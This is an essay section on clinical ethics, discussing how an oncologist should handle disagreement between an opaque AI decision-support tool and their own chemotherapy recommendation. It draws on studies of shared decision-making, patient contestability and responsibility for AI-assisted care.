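*Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 11 cardiologists and 20 patients in the Netherlands, held in 2020 and 2021. Ten of the cardiologists and 11 of the patients thought the doctor should remain fully responsible for a decision made with AI. Three patients thought the doctor should be responsible for the AI's mistakes and the patient for the final decision. Some cardiologists said they would rely on the tool if it confirmed what they already thought. Drogt and colleagues regard this as confirmation bias and consider it as dangerous as following a tool blindly, because the doctor can't then learn from the tool when it disagrees.

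### Four models of the relationship

How much a doctor should leave to the patient depends partly on what the doctor's role is. Emanuel and Emanuel's *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992) describes four ideals of that role, which differ mainly in what they assume about the patient's values.

| Model | The patient's values | What the oncologist would do about the disagreement |
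|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Much the same as the doctor's | Decide which course is better and encourage her to agree |
| Informative | Settled, and known to her | Give her the facts about both courses and carry out her choice |
| Interpretive | Unclear or conflicting | Help her work out what matters most and find the course that fits |
| Deliberative | Open to change through discussion | Also discuss which priorities are worth having, and try to persuade her |

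An oncologist who presents both courses and recommends neither follows the informative model. Emanuel and Emanuel object that people often don't have fixed values to report. The woman has never had numb fingers or a relapse, so she may not know how much she would mind either.

Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative model, in which the doctor may persuade but not coerce. That model suits a doctor talking to a smoker better than it suits this case, because an oncologist has no special knowledge of how much repairing clocks should matter in somebody's life. The interpretive model seems better here, though Emanuel and Emanuel warn that a doctor who is short of time may attribute their own values to the patient and tell her they are hers.

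### Should the oncologist keep quiet?

The best reason for a doctor not to recommend anything is that patients tend to follow recommendations. Scherr, Fagerlin and colleagues (2017), in *Physician Recommendations Trump Patient Preferences in Prostate Cancer Treatment Decisions*, followed 257 American men with early prostate cancer. The men mostly received the treatment their urologist recommended. Those recommendations depended on the men's age and the grade of the tumour, and had little to do with what the men thought of the pros and cons. If the woman's oncologist recommends the three-month option before she has said anything about her hands or her fear of relapse, she may go along with it because her doctor recommended it. She will live with the result, so it seems right that the doctor's opinion shouldn't crowd out hers.

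Honesty can also be a reason not to recommend a treatment. If the tool has been right as often as the oncologist in past disagreements, the oncologist may no longer know which course is better. An oncologist who firmly recommended three months would then be claiming to know more than they do.

But a doctor can admit uncertainty and still make a recommendation, such as "I lean towards three months, but I wouldn't be surprised to be wrong." An oncologist who can't choose between the two courses can say so, explain why, and stay to help her think. An oncologist who has an opinion but conceals it is less help to her.

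Quill and Brody (1996), in *Physician recommendations and patient autonomy*, call this concealment the "independent choice" model. Doctors set out the options and the odds but withhold their experience and advice to avoid influencing the patient too much. Quill and Brody think the model wrongly equates independence with autonomy, because a patient can listen to a strong opinion, argue with it and still decide for herself, and may decide better than she would have alone. In their alternative, "enhanced autonomy", the doctor recommends openly, and doctor and patient negotiate their differences.

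Their objection is particularly strong when a doctor withholds a recommendation because of software. Yesterday the oncologist planned to recommend three months, with reasons the woman could have questioned. If the oncologist withdraws that advice because of a ranking that comes without reasons, the woman loses the only advice she could have examined. She might well feel abandoned, with some justification.

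Choosing can also be a burden. Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009), in *Tragic Choices*, interviewed French and American parents whose newborn babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. The American parents, who had usually made the decision themselves, had more negative feelings about it afterwards than the French parents, whose doctors had usually made it for them. The two countries differ in many other ways, and choosing the length of a course of chemotherapy is far less terrible. Still, if the woman chooses three months and relapses, she may blame herself for rejecting the computer's advice, even though the extra months would probably have made no difference.

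Other people may blame her too. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) studied accidents involving automated systems, including the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Elish argues that people tend to blame the nearest human operator, who often had little control over what the system did. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame and protecting the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver.

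In a hospital the nearest human is normally the doctor. An oncologist who says "the computer and I disagree, so it's up to you" puts the patient in that position. The patient can't inspect the tool, didn't buy it and has never seen another patient's results, and unlike most operators she suffers the harm herself. Drogt and colleagues note that ethicists have urged caution about assigning responsibility to patients, let alone blame. The oncologist may not have intended to shift responsibility. But a note that reads "options discussed, patient chose" doesn't show whether the oncologist was respecting the patient's wishes or avoiding a difficult judgement.

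On balance, an oncologist who has a view should usually give it, after finding out what matters to the patient. It makes sense to wait if the patient wants to think first, and to withhold the view altogether if she asks for that.

### What are they disagreeing about?

Whether the patient should settle a disagreement between the tool and the oncologist depends on why they disagree. Their recommendations may be based on different facts or predictions, they may give different weight to the outcomes, or the reason may be unknown.

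Suppose the tool counted six affected lymph nodes and the oncologist counted two. They disagree about what is in the pathology report, so it would make no sense to ask the woman to choose between their recommendations. She can sometimes supply a missing fact, such as that her fingertips already tingle, but then she is providing evidence rather than choosing a treatment. Nor should she be asked to choose if the tool and the oncologist have the same facts but predict different benefits from the longer course. Statisticians, colleagues and trial data can help to decide whether the gain is nearer two points or five, but her preferences have no bearing on it.

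The tool and the oncologist may instead use the same forecasts but rank the treatments differently, because the tool ranks by disease-free survival alone while the oncologist also counts nerve damage. Neither has made a mistake, but both have substituted somebody else's values for the patient's, and she is the right person to correct them. An oncologist can look for this kind of disagreement by asking the manufacturer which outcome the tool ranks by, which the manufacturer should be able to answer even if the tool is opaque.

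The bare version of the tool doesn't show why it recommends six months. The recommendation could reflect a wrong number, a real sign of higher risk or a decision to ignore side effects, and the patient can't settle the disagreement because nobody can tell her which. But she can still choose between the two courses, and the oncologist can help by working out how many relapses the longer one would have to prevent to be worthwhile for her. If she thinks one relapse is as bad as four cases of nerve damage, the longer course, which causes 31 extra cases per 100 patients, would have to prevent about eight relapses per 100. That is more than four times the benefit that similar patients had in the trials. An unexplained ranking is a poor reason to expect that much, so she could reasonably set it aside.

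She might instead say that a relapse is as bad as 15 cases. She would then need a benefit of only about two points, close to the trial average for FOLFOX, and the doubt about the forecast would matter a great deal. The oncologist shouldn't present this to her as a matter of taste. It would be more honest to say that the medical question is still open, that more checking might help, and that she may have to decide without a clear answer.

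A doctor may leave the choice to the patient if both treatments are medically acceptable on evidence that doesn't come from the tool, and if the remaining choice depends mainly on her values. The doctor must also have checked the factual part of the disagreement as far as is practical, or found that resolving it wouldn't change the patient's mind. Hektoen International (2024) similarly notes that the freedom to choose between two good options is widely accepted, while choosing an objectively worse one is more complicated.

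The patient keeps the right to refuse either treatment, whatever the reason her oncologist and the software disagree, but that right doesn't make her responsible for deciding which recommendation is correct.

### A conversation about three months or six

Macri and Roberts propose a five-part guide that starts with questions doctors should ask themselves before using an AI tool with patients. The doctor and patient then establish what each understands about the illness, explore the patient's values, review the suitable options and choose one. Macri and Roberts leave it to later research to find out whether the guide improves decisions.

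The woman's oncologist first checks that the tool was given the right number of nodes, stage, age, blood results and planned drugs. The oncologist also asks the manufacturer or the hospital whether anyone has tested the tool on lower-risk patients taking FOLFOX, because a good result in patients with advanced bowel cancer would be only weak evidence that it works for her.

If the disagreement remains, the oncologist asks a colleague for an opinion, preferably before revealing what the tool ranked first. The oncologist could also take the case to the tumour board. A 2016 review by Pillay and colleagues found that such meetings changed the diagnosis for 4% to 45% of patients, depending on the study, but found little evidence that they improved patients' outcomes. There is time for this because the first three months of treatment are the same in both plans.

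At the appointment, the oncologist describes what might happen to the patient on each course. It helps to call the courses "three months" and "six months", because "my plan" and "the computer's plan" may make the patient feel she is being asked whom she trusts. The oncologist might say: "In the trials, for every 100 people with a cancer like yours on these drugs, one or two more were alive and free of cancer after three years if they had six months of treatment instead of three. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. About 48 in 100 had troublesome numbness or tingling around the time of the six-month treatment, compared with 17 in 100 for three months. It eased for many of them, but in one trial 16 in 100 still had some nerve damage five years after the six-month treatment, compared with 8 in 100 after three months."

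A decision aid that shows these figures would probably help. The 2024 Cochrane review by Stacey and colleagues pooled 209 trials of decision aids with more than 107,000 participants. People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge than those who received usual care, and were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. They were also more likely to choose an option that matched their informed values. Using an aid during the consultation added about a minute and a half. Regret was much the same with or without an aid, which suggests that helping people take part in a decision doesn't have to burden them more. The trials compared aids with usual care, so they can't show how well an aid would work when an AI tool and a doctor disagree.

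Then the oncologist mentions the tool and says what nobody can explain. With the forecasting version, the oncologist might say, "Our software predicts that five more people in 100 like you would be free of cancer with the longer course. That's more than the trials suggest. I've checked the information it used, and I can't find out why its figure is higher. It may have detected something real, or it may be wrong." If the hospital has checked the tool's past forecasts, the oncologist should tell the patient the result. With the bare version, the oncologist has less to say and should not make up a plausible reason for the recommendation.

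The oncologist should then ask how she uses her hands on an ordinary day. He should also ask how she would feel if the cancer came back after three months of treatment, and how she would feel if she had six months and could no longer hold a screwdriver. He should ask both of these questions, since either one alone would push her towards an answer. One of the Dutch cardiologists whom Drogt and colleagues interviewed asks worried patients who want an extra scan whether they really think it will reassure them. The oncologist could ask the woman the same about the last three months of chemotherapy. If she would worry just as much afterwards, peace of mind is a weak reason for having them.

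The oncologist now makes a recommendation and gives the patient a reason she can correct: "You've told me that your work matters more to you than a small difference in the odds, so I'd have three months." If the patient had said that nothing frightened her more than a relapse, the oncologist could recommend six months. That would match the tool's ranking, but the recommendation would be based on her priorities and the trial results. Schuitmaker, Drogt and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, reviewed 58 articles, some of which argue that patients may expect this of a doctor: to judge what the AI's output is worth, compare it with the doctor's own opinion and relate it to what the patient wants.

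The patient may disagree with the recommendation. According to the trade article *Autonomy begins with doctor-patient dialogue*, Quill thinks a doctor who disagrees with a patient's choice should have an "intense exchange" with the patient to find common ground, and that the two usually agree if they are willing to understand the issues. If they still disagree, the patient's choice should stand, because both options are acceptable.

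Before the patient leaves, the oncologist asks her to explain in her own words the possible benefits and drawbacks of the extra three months. Clinicians call this teach-back, and it checks how clearly the doctor explained the choice as well as how well the patient understood it. Fink and colleagues tried a version of it in a randomised trial with 575 American surgical patients, published in 2010. Patients who repeated the information back scored 71% on a test of understanding, and those who didn't scored 68%. The average gain was small for a few extra minutes, but teach-back can still catch an important misunderstanding in an individual patient. If a woman says that six months "gets rid of the cancer for certain", the oncologist can correct her on the spot.

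Finally, the oncologist records what the tool ranked first, which information it used, what the checks found and what the colleague thought. The note should also give the recommendation and the woman's reasons, roughly in her own words. "Chose three months because she needs her fingers for work and accepts a slightly higher risk of relapse" is more useful than "patient preference", especially if she and the oncologist review the decision after three months.

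### Contesting the advice

Some patients will want to challenge what they have heard. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, think the need for explainable medical AI is best understood as a need to let patients do this. A right merely to say "I disagree" is of little use to a patient, so they argue for effective contestability, which means that she can get the information she needs to challenge the result. They wrote about diagnosis, but their four dimensions fit the running case quite well.

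| What she might contest | What she would need to know | Who could tell her |
|---|---|---|
| The use of her data | What kinds of data the tool used and where they came from | Her oncologist |
| Bias | What data the developers trained the tool on, who labelled them, and how anyone tested for bias | The manufacturer |
| Performance | How accurate the tool is and how anyone measured it, which inputs mattered most, what the alternatives were, and what would change the result | The manufacturer or hospital for accuracy, but perhaps nobody for the inputs |
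| The division of work | What the AI did, what the professionals did, and who is responsible | Her oncologist |

Ploug and Holm think doctors must always tell patients that AI advice played a part, but needn't give everyone the rest of this information, because most patients won't contest anything. Developers and hospitals must still have it ready, and hospitals must train staff to explain it.

They also argue that contestability does not limit a tool's accuracy, because nobody needs to follow the calculation. This is mostly right, since much of the table concerns how people built and tested the tool. The exception is the requirement to disclose the most important inputs. For an opaque tool, that information has to come from a post-hoc explanation, which Ploug and Holm (2025) acknowledge in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* may not reflect how the system works.

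That later paper lists questions that patients might reasonably ask, including what the AI advised and why the doctor did or didn't follow it, and traces them to different kinds of puzzlement. A patient may want to know how certain the conclusion is, be surprised by it, or suspect that something has gone wrong. A doctor who answers a suspicious patient by listing the inputs that influenced the AI's advice hasn't dealt with her worry. If the woman asks "Why does the computer want me to have more?", she may be wondering whether her oncologist is trying to save the hospital money. The oncologist has to find that out before answering.

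She might also want to contest the oncologist's decision to overrule the tool. Ploug and Holm think doctors' decisions should be contestable too, though they don't work out what a doctor would have to disclose. The patient can ask for the reasons, point out anything that doesn't fit her case and see another oncologist. Holm (2024) lists what patients need when AI is involved, including a right to a second opinion, effective contestation and the option of care from humans only.

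Existing legal rights to contest a decision are narrower. According to *The Right to Explanation in AI*, Quebec's Law 5 lets patients give their observations to a staff member who can review the decision, but only if it was based exclusively on automated processing. The GDPR has a similar right to contest automated decisions and express a view about them, but *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* notes that nobody has to act on that view. Since an oncologist makes the decision in the woman's case, her chance to contest it depends mostly on how the conversation goes.

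### "You decide"

She may listen to all of this and still prefer that her oncologist decide, as many patients do. Degner and Sloan reported in 1992 that 59% of 436 people with newly diagnosed cancer wanted their doctors to make the treatment decisions, while 64% of 482 members of the public thought they would want to choose for themselves if they got cancer. Patients have probably become keener to take part since then, but healthy people who design choices for the sick may still overestimate how much patients want to decide. Hektoen International mentions an American study in which Spanish-speaking patients preferred a more paternalistic doctor, but an oncologist can easily ask a patient what she wants and shouldn't guess from her language or background.

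If the oncologist insisted that she choose, in the name of her autonomy, that would not respect what she had just said. But the oncologist can't decide well without knowing how she feels about her hands and about relapse. She can explain this and still leave the decision to the oncologist, who should tell her the chosen course and the reasons for it, and make sure she agrees.

A patient who says "you decide" is trusting her oncologist's judgement, so the oncologist has to make the decision and not simply pass it on to the software. Gerdes (2025) describes a "double paternalism", in which the doctor follows an accurate tool that nobody can understand and the patient follows the doctor. If the oncologist has no judgement to offer on this question and means to follow the tool's ranking, the patient should know that before she hands the decision over.
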